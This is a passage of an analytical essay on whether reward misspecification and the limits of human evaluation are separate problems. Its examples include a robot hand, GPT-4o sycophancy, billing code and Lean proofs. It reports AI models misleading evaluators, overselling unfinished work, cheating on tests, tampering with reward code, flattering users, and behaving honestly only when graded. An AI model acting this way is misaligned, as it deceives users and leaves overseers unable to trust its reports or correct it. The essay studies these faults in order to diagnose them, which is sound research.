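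The obvious objection to this experiment is that the evaluators had limited time. Readers without a time limit had produced the answer key for the reading task, so more patient evaluators could presumably have caught many of the errors. J was therefore probably close to T for that task, with much of the discrepancy between R and J. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so the study can't show how much of the effect would remain under careful inspection. But time pressure on the people who supplied the training verdicts can't be the whole explanation, because the task-specific reward model was trained on untimed verdicts and acceptance of wrong answers still rose by about as much as with the Chatbot Arena model.

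Quick verdicts are also common in practice. Wen and colleagues point out that companies train and advertise their models using ratings from anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each rating. Developers often discover a gamed reward by reading a few outputs, but this spot check may give them the same false impression as other human evaluators.

Automatic detection did not make up for the human evaluators' mistakes. Other researchers had built a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and it almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model, it did little better than guessing. A method's success against deception that researchers have planted is therefore poor evidence that it will catch misleading outputs that arise from ordinary training.

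### Overselling on hard-to-check tasks

Today's models are far more capable than the ones in that experiment, but the evidence about them is less controlled. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) draws mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, along with other users' impressions. He writes that the models oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He says this happens mostly on large or difficult tasks, on work outside ordinary software engineering, and where a program can't easily check the result.

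In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper's results and test some further ideas, and told it to work on its own and be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning this in its report. On large tasks, the reports tended to include long lists of completed work, sometimes with tick marks, that implied everything was done. The models usually skipped the trickier parts, where failure would have been most visible. When he asked directly whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically answered that they had not.

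Greenblatt also had separate copies of the model review the work, which helped in straightforward cases. But misleading write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewers, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that involved cheating could look better despite achieving less, so the reviewers' ratings were sometimes a poor guide to real progress.

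He thinks the main cause is how companies grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If a grader penalises a visible failure but overlooks a missing section, a model scores higher by leaving out the section and not mentioning it. This explanation fits the behaviour he describes, but he offers it tentatively and has not seen the training data. He believes the models have picked up a loose collection of habits that made work look successful in training, and are not pursuing a hidden plan.

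Some of Greenblatt's observations could have other explanations. Opus 4.5 often stopped shortly before it ran out of room for further text, so it may partly have learned to avoid that limit. Greenblatt acknowledges that it is often unclear whether a model is unwilling to do something or unable to. He also runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the edge of their ability, which probably brings out the problem. Tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do, and his observations can't fully separate the two. A better test would give a model equally difficult tasks that differ only in how easily a grader can check them.

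The laboratories' published accounts only partly match Greenblatt's. According to him, Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would lead a reader to expect very well-aligned models. He attributes the difference between those reports and his own experience partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic relying too much on its own metrics and internal experience, and he suspects that commercial incentives may also play a role. But the companies have measured related behaviour in later models. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures confirm that recent models make false claims of success, but they don't show that the problem is worse on hard-to-check work, because an impossible coding task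 is easy to check.

Greenblatt's forecasts will help to test his view. He gave about a 70% chance that by April 2027 the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear by then. Both forecasts apply to tasks about as demanding for future models as his were for the models of early 2026. He thought it very likely, however, that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. Companies have a stronger commercial reason to fix the failures that customers notice than the ones customers miss.

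### Tasks without an answer key

Greenblatt's last forecast will be the hardest to check. Wen and colleagues had an answer key, so they could show that approval rose without any gain in correctness. If a developer trained a model to write safety proposals and experts then approved 20% more of them, the proposals might have improved, or the model might have learned what experts find persuasive. The approval rate alone couldn't distinguish between the two. Nobody has yet directly tested how training on human verdicts affects work of this kind, where no ground truth exists.

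Evidence from tasks with a known answer may carry over to tasks without one, but this is an assumption. Evaluators who miss errors in programs could be better or worse at judging research, and a model can mislead them about research in different ways than about programs. Hiding the answer key from evaluators doesn't solve this problem, because researchers can do so only for tasks that have a key.

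Evaluators could sometimes wait for a project's results before judging the proposal. Each of the 50 proposals in TASTE is for a four-month project by two people, so carrying them all out would take 400 person-months, or about 33 years of one person's work. Even then, someone would have to decide how much each finding mattered for the safety of future systems. Differences over what makes a proposal valuable already accounted for about a fifth of the researchers' disagreements.

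## Telling the two apart: tests and borderline cases

Bad work can get a high score because the reward was gamed or because the evaluator was misled, and these faults need different repairs. If the reward R differs from the evaluators' careful verdict J, developers can bring R closer to the judgment their evaluators can already make. If J differs from the true value T, the evaluators first need new knowledge or better tools. Three tests help show which repair is needed.

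The inspection test is whether the same evaluators would reverse their verdict if they saw the whole behaviour and had time to study it. If they would, the fault is reward misspecification, but if they would still approve of bad work, the fault is the limits of human evaluation.

The repetition test is to collect more feedback of the same kind and see whether the fault disappears. Suppose a reward model has learned from 50 comparisons of legal advice and scores such advice inaccurately. If 5,000 more comparisons by the same raters fix this, the raters were able to judge the advice all along, so the fault is misspecification. If the fault persists, it could be of either type, because hurried raters may keep making a mistake they would correct if they had an hour to think.

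In the events test, we check what contradicts the high score. If the reward is misspecified, people disagree with the score once they look closely at the output, whereas if evaluation has failed, they agree with it and later events show that they and the score were wrong. Late discovery alone is weak evidence that evaluation failed, since OpenAI took months to trace the source of the goblins in ChatGPT's responses even though any reader could see them.

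One episode can contain several faults. The forum essay *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* describes a hide-and-seek game in which the hiders learned to throw a ramp out of the play area so that the seekers couldn't use it. The usual diagnosis is a misspecified reward, but the essay also attributes the failure to the simulated physics that let the ramp leave. A commenter objected that a list of root causes doesn't divide the safety problem into parts that people could solve separately. The tests therefore work best on one error at a time, with a possible repair in mind.

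### The robot hand

Rogero lists the simulated hand that seemed to grasp a ball as an early example of reward hacking. But the reward came from people, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) says the policy tricked its evaluators.

More comparisons of clips from the same camera would have reinforced the reward model's mistake, while trying to lift the ball would have shown within seconds that the evaluators were wrong. Both results point to the limits of human evaluation as the source of the error.

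The inspection test is less clear. More time with the original picture wouldn't have helped, but OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. A second camera would presumably have worked too. The evaluators needed a better view rather than new expertise. The error therefore belongs to J − T if they can only have the original picture, and to R − J if the lines or a second camera count as available.

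The lines appeared in the clips that people judged during training, so they corrected the reward as well as people's judgments. If OpenAI had added them only for a final check, its staff could have caught the fault, but the reward would have stayed wrong.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

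The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the release checks specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response instead and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

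The result of the inspection test here depends on who counts as the evaluator. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its testers had sensed a problem, though they weren't looking for sycophancy specifically. By their standard, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a misspecified reward. But users rate one reply at a time. Someone who is angry with a friend may sincerely like a reply that takes their side, and regret following it only after the friendship ends. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Any harm of this kind would show up as a disagreement between users' ratings and later events.

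A common explanation for sycophancy is that raters prefer replies that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three collections of human comparisons. An AI grader scored each reply from 0 (a strong challenge to the user's claim) to 6 (explicit validation). The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

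| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where the user is right. The last column, which matters more for sycophancy, shows that Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured agreement with bad moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. People can therefore reject misplaced agreement under some conditions, which is some evidence for misspecification. But the raters, conversations and instructions all differed, so the comparison can't show that Arena's voters would change their minds after more thought.

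Training can turn a modest preference into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual objective, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each reply by

exp(βr)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of optimisation. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting the user. The rate of agreement rises to 40% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 6. A model that starts by agreeing only 1% of the time reaches about 3% and 17%.

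Optimisation amplifies the bias but doesn't create it, so the bias must come from the reward. If the reward comes from a test suite or proof checker, Shapira and colleagues call the bias a specification failure, because a correct checker would distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the reward comes from people's choices, they regard the bias as a statistical pattern left by the raters. This pattern doesn't show which failure has occurred, because hurried raters can produce it even if they would choose differently on reflection.

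More thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the same users would probably not have fixed GPT-4o, because raters working under the same conditions may share a bias (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the bias towards agreement, because a choice between two replies doesn't record whether the winner was better or merely more agreeable. That claim seems too strong, given how little the Community Alignment annotators favoured agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters and a better balance of valid and invalid claims in the data, which amounts to collecting different feedback.

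### A grader that its developers would overrule

It is easy to mistake the grader's verdict for J when the grader is an AI system. To create such a case, Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 values that appear in real conversations with AI systems and picked 20 that seemed likely to make an AI grader favour sycophantic replies, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with rubrics that emphasised one of these values and others with rubrics that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the value. The effect is small, and the researchers had selected the values to produce it. Values chosen at random pushed the rate in both directions.

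A developer who asks for supportive replies presumably doesn't want the model to endorse false claims, and would reject a reply that did. The fault is misspecification, because people can judge whether a reply does this. Three of the researchers judged 299 replies to check their measure of inappropriate agreement.

The repetition test would be misleading on its own here. More scores from the same grader would repeat its error, but the grader is part of the reward, not the evaluator. Its errors belong to R − J as long as a person would overrule it. If the developers rely on the grader because they can't judge the work themselves, they may accept the same bad answer even after careful study, in which case the error belongs to J − T.

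### Code that fails a year later

Suppose an agent writes a billing program. The program passes all its tests, and an experienced programmer approves it after a ten-minute review, but a year later it stops sending invoices. Whether the failure comes from reward misspecification or from the limits of human evaluation depends on why the program stopped sending them.

The program may have used a security certificate that expired after 365 days. If the expiry date was in the files, the reviewer could have found it in an afternoon. That would make this a case of misspecification, even though nobody noticed the fault for a year.

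Or the program may search the whole customer list each time it writes an invoice. Billing 100 customers then takes about 10,000 steps, but billing 20,000 takes 400 million. A reviewer who missed this in the code could still find it within minutes by running the program with simulated customers. As with the robot's second camera, the classification depends on whether that test counts as available.

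The bank might also have changed its payment system after the reviewer approved the code. If it had not yet planned the change at that point, no inspection could have revealed the problem. One such failure is weak evidence of the limits of human evaluation, because those limits involve systematic error and the reviewer may have chosen the best program available and been unlucky. The error would be systematic if reviewers regularly preferred programs that break when outside services change, and training would then produce more of those programs.

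The events test can't separate these cases, because the program stops after a year in all of them.

### Two switches

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a user who knows what they want but is wrong about how the world works. An agent can press one of two switches, after which it can't act again. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. The user wants the safe state but is wrong about which switch leads there.

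Mechergui and Sreedharan represent the user's expectations as limits on how often the agent visits certain states, such as never visiting an unsafe state. They call a reward "human-sufficient" if every policy the user thinks it might produce would meet those expectations in the world as the user imagines it. Such a reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the real world violates an expectation.

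Suppose the left switch is safe, but the user believes the right one is. The user will reject a reward that favours the left switch, though it would work, and accept only one that favours the right switch, which sends the agent to the unsafe state. This example proves the theorem that sometimes no reward can both look right to the user and produce what the user wants.

The example depends on rewarding actions. The agent does nothing in either end state, so it can earn reward only by pressing a switch. If the user could instead reward arrival in the safe state, they would accept that reward function, and an agent that knew the wiring would press the left switch.

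Mechergui and Sreedharan describe the fault as reward misspecification. That description is right if the user can watch the agent reach the unsafe state, because they would then immediately reverse their verdict. If the user has to approve the action beforehand, more time won't help unless someone shows them the wiring, and adding approvers who share their false belief won't help either. In that case the fault lies in J, and the user may learn of it only through an accident.

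The user's expectations are sound throughout, so the researchers' algorithm asks about them rather than the reward, for example whether the agent needs to avoid a certain state. In simulated grids of up to 144 squares, it needed between one and 14 questions on average, depending on the task, and its policies met every expectation. A simplified version of an earlier method, designed to infer one true reward from the stated one, violated about one to six expectations on average. The simulation supplied correct answers, and the algorithm was given the user's false beliefs in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how well the algorithm would work with real people.

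### A proof that nobody has to read

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof are correct.

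Poor human judgement is harmless where neither the reward nor the check on it depends on that judgement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported on the day of the release that the whole library compiled and that two independently written checkers had accepted the full proof. No team could carefully read its 17 million lines in a day, but nobody had to judge the steps. A developer who used such checkers as a reward would get accurate scores for the steps, even though people could not confirm them by reading.

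The checkers verify that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a person has to read only about 20 lines to judge all the release's claims, including a more general hypothesis that Alpöge also proved.

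Even a short formal statement can contain a mistake. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the zeta function to Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Loeffler's first version of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude 1, where the function is undefined. Lean requires a value everywhere, so the library assigns one, which happens to be about −0.977. If it had been 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false, because the real part of 1 is not 1/2. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem.

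Experts can often catch such mistakes by reading the statement, so these mistakes are cases of misspecification. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty statement of Fermat's last theorem that Lean would accept as well-formed. It asserts that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 refutes it.

A correct proof of the wrong statement is more dangerous, because every checker will accept it. In October 2026, OpenAI published Lean code for 290 theorems, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that these files proved the main theorems, but a reward that counted every accepted file as a proof of the main theorem would have scored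 them as successes.

Inspection gets harder when a statement relies on many new definitions. The AI company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In mid-November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

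The length of the proof matters much less. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the shorter version's theorem statements are identical to the original ones. People therefore had the same few lines to judge as before.

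### How much inspection counts as available

More feedback of the same kind would not have fixed any of these faults. The repetition test can show whether there was too little data, but deciding the harder cases depends on what people could have found out by other means.

| Case | What would change the evaluators' verdict | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Depth lines or a second camera | Depends on the view available |
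| GPT-4o | For testers, a check for sycophancy; for some users, perhaps only later harm | Misspecification by the testers' standard; possibly both by the users' |
| AI grader that developers would overrule | Reading the reply | Misspecification |
| Code with an expiring certificate | A longer review | Misspecification |
| Code that slows down as customers are added | A test with simulated customers | Depends on the tools available |
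| Code that fails after an unforeseeable change | Nothing available at the time | Limit of evaluation if the error is systematic, otherwise bad luck |
| Two switches | Seeing the result or the wiring | Depends on whether the user can see either before judging |
| Misstated theorem of a few lines | An expert reading the statement | Misspecification |
| Misstated theorem with thousands of lines of definitions | Experts checking every definition | Depends on the time and expertise available |

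The tests are clear when people would overrule the reward with the tools they already have, or when nothing available at the time could have corrected a systematic error. In other cases, the answer depends on which inspections count as available. An inspection counts if someone could do it thoroughly on one output, even if inspecting every output would be impractical. For example, if it takes three hours to find an expiring certificate in one program, reviewing 30,000 programs would take 90,000 hours, or about 45 years of full-time work. The fault is still misspecification, because reviewers could study a sample and developers could use the findings to correct the reward. But waiting a year to see whether the code works does not count when a developer has to score it today.

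Developers who want to use the distinction should therefore specify who the evaluators are, and how much time and which tools they have, before examining a failure. Once people know what went wrong, they can easily imagine an inspection that would have caught it, and almost any failure can then look like misspecification.

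## Whether these are two problems or one

Reward misspecification and the limits of human evaluation may not be separate problems if the diagnosis of a failure can depend on which inspections we assume were available. Some researchers keep them separate. Others treat both as misspecification, trace both to poor evaluation, or think both labels distract from how training generalises.

### Separate faults with separate repairs

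Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF by its three steps: feedback, reward model and policy. Any step can fail even if the step before it went well. A reward model can generalize wrongly from correct labels, or it can accurately reproduce the judgments of people who approved bad work. These faults need different repairs, so if that makes them different problems, misspecification and the limits of evaluation are two problems.

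Casper and colleagues mark each fault as either tractable or fundamental, to show that the repairs differ. Developers could overcome a fundamental fault only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

| Step | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Unrepresentative or prejudiced evaluators; sabotage by an evaluator; careless mistakes; missing information; skewed choice of examples | Tasks too hard for people to judge; evaluators who can be misled; the cost of good feedback; the extra effort of giving detailed feedback |
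| Reward model | Difficulty of testing the reward model | One person's values may not fit a reward function; different people's values don't fit a single function; wrong lessons from correct labels; hacking of any imperfect reward |

Casper and colleagues consider missing information a tractable problem because developers can show evaluators everything the policy observes, although presenting it clearly may be difficult. They consider hard tasks a fundamental problem because human intelligence is limited. They also classify learning the wrong lesson from correct labels as fundamental, because no finite sample can perfectly represent an unlimited range of situations. Better sampling still helps in practice, and they call this case borderline and the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft.

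The table only partly supports the claim that there are two problems. Each step has some faults that are tractable and some that are fundamental, so a developer who knows that a fault lies in the feedback still doesn't know whether RLHF can fix it. The steps also don't exactly match the two brackets R − J and J − T. Careless mistakes are faults in the feedback, but they belong to R − J because an evaluator who looked again would correct them.

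Casper and colleagues describe the same gap under both steps. They say that models can game evaluations because the reward model learns what people approve of, not what is truly desirable, and when discussing reward hacking they again say that reward models reflect "human approval instead of human benefit". If the same gap is a fault in both steps, the steps may not separate two problems. A defender of the division could answer that the gap arises only once. When a reward model reproduces careful human approval perfectly, R equals J and the whole error is J − T, whichever step it is listed under.

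The two kinds of fault can still make each other worse when training proceeds in rounds. The reward model influences what the policy writes, and people's judgments of that writing are used to train the next reward model. Suppose a reward model scores short answers too low. The policy stops writing them, so people never get to show that they like short answers. The error began in the reward model, but the new feedback lacks the information needed to correct it.

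### Human approval as part of the specification

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recognises only two sources of misalignment: specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. It counts a specification as flawed if the reward function or the training data gives the system incentives that conflict with its designers' wishes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) had already attributed specification gaming to faulty feedback in the training data. The argument for treating bad evaluation as misspecification is:

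1. Any signal that trains the system should reflect the designers' wishes, and is a flawed specification if it doesn't.
2. In RLHF, human approval is such a signal.
3. Misled evaluators approve of outputs that conflict with the designers' wishes.
4. Their approval is therefore a flawed specification.

In a DeepMind hypothetical, human programmers review a coding system's proposed changes, and the system earns reward for each change that goes into use. It learns to write mediocre tests that are easy to pass and to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. DeepMind's researchers say a system is gaming an imperfect specification when it deceives overseers into giving positive feedback, whether or not the overseers could have found the problem with more time.

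Critics could object that such a broad category hides what a developer needs to know. Reward models often favour long answers, for example, and DeepMind's researchers consider two explanations. Raters may prefer informative answers, which tend to be long, and the reward model may learn to favour length instead. Or the raters may prefer length itself, especially if they are tired or find the content hard to judge. More examples of short, informative answers should help in the first case, but in the second the raters would probably mark those answers down too.

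Naming the source of a failure doesn't have to determine how to fix it. DeepMind's researchers discuss raters' biases separately from the reward model's errors. They also distinguish methods that improve human feedback from methods that accept flawed feedback and try to influence what the system learns from it.

Their account does differ from a simple split between R − J and J − T, because it takes into account what the AI system knows. They want feedback as good as a person could give after understanding all the system's reasons for an output and reflecting on it without limit. If J* stands for that ideal verdict, the limit of human evaluation has two parts:

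J − T = (J − J*) + (J* − T)

J − J* comes from what the system knows that the evaluators miss, and from any faults in their judgement that further reflection would correct. J* − T includes harm that even the system could not have predicted. DeepMind's researchers class such harm as a mistake rather than misalignment. Their example is an AI system that designs a new compound without knowing that it has destructive properties.

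In the case of the floor polish that slowly ruins the wood, the owner's careful verdict was 9 and the true value was 4. If the robot's network contains the information that the polish is harmful, J* is 4 and the whole five-point error is misalignment. If nothing in the robot could predict the damage, J* is 9 and the error is a mistake. In practice, extracting information from the network would help only in the first case.

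### Evaluation as the root

A third view holds that poor evaluation is the root of both problems. If people could evaluate the system's behaviour well, they would notice the damage a bad reward was doing and change the reward. The faults that last are therefore the ones evaluators can't see.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, comes close to this view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025. If a person can read a transcript and tell whether something is wrong, developers have ground truth and can try different fixes until the fault disappears. Hubinger therefore considers detectable reward hacking an easy problem and expects developers to overcome it. He thinks the hard part is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, because the overseers can't obtain ground truth.

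He did not think the models of 2025 had reached that point. Some transcripts were so long that reviewers benefited from a model's help, but people could still understand what the models were doing. Ground truth can also be missing for other reasons. The safety proposals in the experiment by Baig and colleagues were easy to read, but nobody knew which projects would succeed.

This view is weakest in assuming that a fault can be repaired once it is recognised. Any programmer can see that editing a test is cheating, yet some coding agents cheat often. OpenAI removed the reward behind ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, but too late for GPT-5.5.

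A defender could say that these are delays, which developers can overcome with enough effort. Some models rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, so high rates of cheating are not inevitable. But this supports only the modest claim that developers can't reliably repair what nobody can detect, not the claim that poor evaluation causes every bad reward.

Hubinger treats generalisation as a separate problem, but he similarly argues that developers have found it manageable so far because they could check how their models had generalised.

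### The finite-evaluation model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to derive reward hacking from the limits of evaluation mathematically. They adapt a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees with several tasks neglect the ones that their employer finds hard to measure. Wang and Huang start from five axioms:

- **Quality has several dimensions.** The number of dimensions, N, is at least two.
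- **Evaluation is finite.** It covers only K dimensions, fewer than N. This applies to reward models, human ratings, automatic checks and any combination of them.
- **Optimisation works.** The agent responds to the evaluation.
- **Resources are limited.** Effort spent on one dimension is not available for another.
- **Tools interact.** Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do many pairs of tools, since an agent can use two tools correctly but combine them badly.

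The proof needs further assumptions. True value is a weighted sum of the dimensions, and effort on each dimension has diminishing returns. The agent also behaves as if it were maximising its own weighted sum, with these weights:

measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the dimension's true weight and r is its weight in the evaluation. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the designers' goal, drives the agent's behaviour.

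Suppose a coding agent divides 100 units of effort between passing tests and writing readable code. The two matter equally, but the evaluation covers only the tests, with r and w both equal to 1. If the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split is 50–50, which gives a true value of 14.1. With λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80 units on tests and 20 on readability, and the true value falls to 13.4. With λ = 0.9, it spends about 99 units on tests, and the true value falls to 10.9.

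Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their axiom about finite evaluation does not distinguish between a flawed reward and a mistaken evaluator. If their model is right, both problems are cases of incomplete evaluation.

The theorem doesn't say how large the loss must be. With λ = 0.01, the coding agent loses less than a thousandth of a point, which nobody would notice. λ also depends on how far the agent has taken on the designers' goal, so in this model the loss has a cause other than evaluation. An agent with λ = 0 would write readable code even if nobody checked it.

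Wang and Huang consider the objection that one evaluator could judge the work as a whole. They reply that a single score gives only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator, and leaves the agent free to vary its work in every other direction. But a single score is enough if it gives every quality the right weight. If an evaluator added the value of the tests to the value of the readability, an agent that maximised the total would split its effort evenly. The damage comes from evaluators overlooking a quality or giving it the wrong weight. Wang and Huang assume that evaluators do this and derive the consequences, but they do not show that evaluation must be incomplete in this way.

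The result about tools is more informative. If every pair of tools interacts, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 dimensions of quality, and one with 100 tools has at least 5,050. Developers who can check only five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. These percentages count every interaction equally, though many may matter little.

### How training generalises

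Some researchers think both labels overemphasize the reward. Many different goals can fit the same training rewards, and which one the system learns also depends on its inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training method to reach some solutions more readily than others. Knowing that a reward was misspecified, or that an evaluator was misled, is therefore not enough to predict what the system will pursue.

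One source of support is goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples from deep learning. The effects of a flawed reward can also spread unexpectedly. In one experiment, models that could game their reward in minor ways during training, such as by flattering users, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that determined their reward. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites evidence that reward hacking learned in real coding environments can lead to broader misalignment.

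Hubinger mentions a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The reward remains just as flawed, so if this stops the misbehaviour from spreading, the reward alone can't have determined what the model learned.

Richard Ngo's 2022 essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* explains why it can be hard to tell which of the two problems caused a system's misbehaviour. A simple test is whether the misbehaviour would have earned a high reward under the original reward function. If so, the reward was misspecified, and if not, the system misgeneralised. But in a very different environment, there may be many reasonable ways to apply the original reward, even when it comes from human raters. Raters who taught a robot to clean offices might disagree about whether it should dust the exhibits in a museum.

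Ngo therefore suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few examples would have been enough, the rewards were the main cause. If the system would have learned the same goal under almost any rewards, the cause was its inductive biases. The answer is a matter of degree and can change with technology. For example, if developers learn to reward a network's internal activations as well as its behaviour, they may be able to prevent more failures by changing the reward.

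*A misalignment taxonomy*, a 2026 forum essay, lists five kinds of inner misalignment, where the AI system's goals depart from the training objective, and two kinds of outer misalignment, where training rewards the wrong things. One of the outer kinds covers graders' mistakes, their lack of time or knowledge, unrepresentative graders, and automated misclassifications that a person would have rejected. This category combines most of R − J and J − T, but it includes errors only if they shape the goals the system learns.

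A commenter on the essay points out that any failure to generalise can be described as a failure to specify the right training. Developers could always have chosen different examples or a different method, so asking what would have prevented a failure may not separate the causes. The commenter suggests instead comparing the objective with the designers' intention, and then the system's goals with the objective. Ngo avoids the difficulty differently, by asking how much the rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure.

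The emphasis on generalisation adds little when a system works in conditions similar to its training. If training rewarded a coding agent for editing tests and the agent then edits tests in a similar project, the bad reward is enough to explain the behaviour. Ngo agrees that incorrect rewards are the more likely cause in familiar conditions, and that inductive biases are the more likely cause in unfamiliar ones.

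### Where the predictions differ

The proponents of these views don't spell out all of the following predictions, but their premises suggest them.

| View | Evaluators get more time | Tests get stricter | Systems exceed their evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two problems | Careless errors become rarer, but errors on hard tasks remain | Cheating on the tests falls, but reviewers misjudge other work as before | Even a reward model that copies careful verdicts perfectly is inadequate |
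| All misspecification | The same | The same | The same |
| Evaluation is the root | Developers also find and repair more bad rewards | Agents neglect whatever the tests still miss | Developers can no longer find and repair reward hacking |
| Generalisation matters most | Behaviour in training improves, but behaviour elsewhere may not | Systems learn either not to cheat or not to get caught | The result depends on how earlier training generalises |

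The two views that disagree about the name "misspecification" make the same predictions. The other views differ most clearly in what they predict about stricter tests. In Wang and Huang's model, suppose λ is 0.5 and a third quality, security, matters as much as passing tests and readability. If developers measure only the tests, the agent spends about 67 units of effort on them and 17 on each of the other two qualities. If developers also measure readability, the agent spends 44 units each on tests and readability and only 11 on security. The true value rises from 16.3 to 16.7, but security gets worse. Casper and colleagues' division doesn't imply such a decline, so researchers could look for it by tightening some tests and separately measuring the qualities that the tests don't cover.

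Stricter tests might also teach the wrong lesson. Ngo points out that a system penalised for misbehaving may learn only that people are likely to catch that kind of misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues found a related pattern in a late version of o3, which usually kept a promise only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

As systems become more capable than their evaluators, the two problems become harder to tell apart. According to Bowkis and colleagues, optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Improving the evaluation could then be self-defeating, because the agent might weaken it faster than developers could strengthen it.

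Wang and Huang give only a partial argument for this conjecture. It assumes that evaluation coverage never increases as agents become more capable, which may be false if capable AI systems also help the evaluators. Machine-checked proofs are another exception.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

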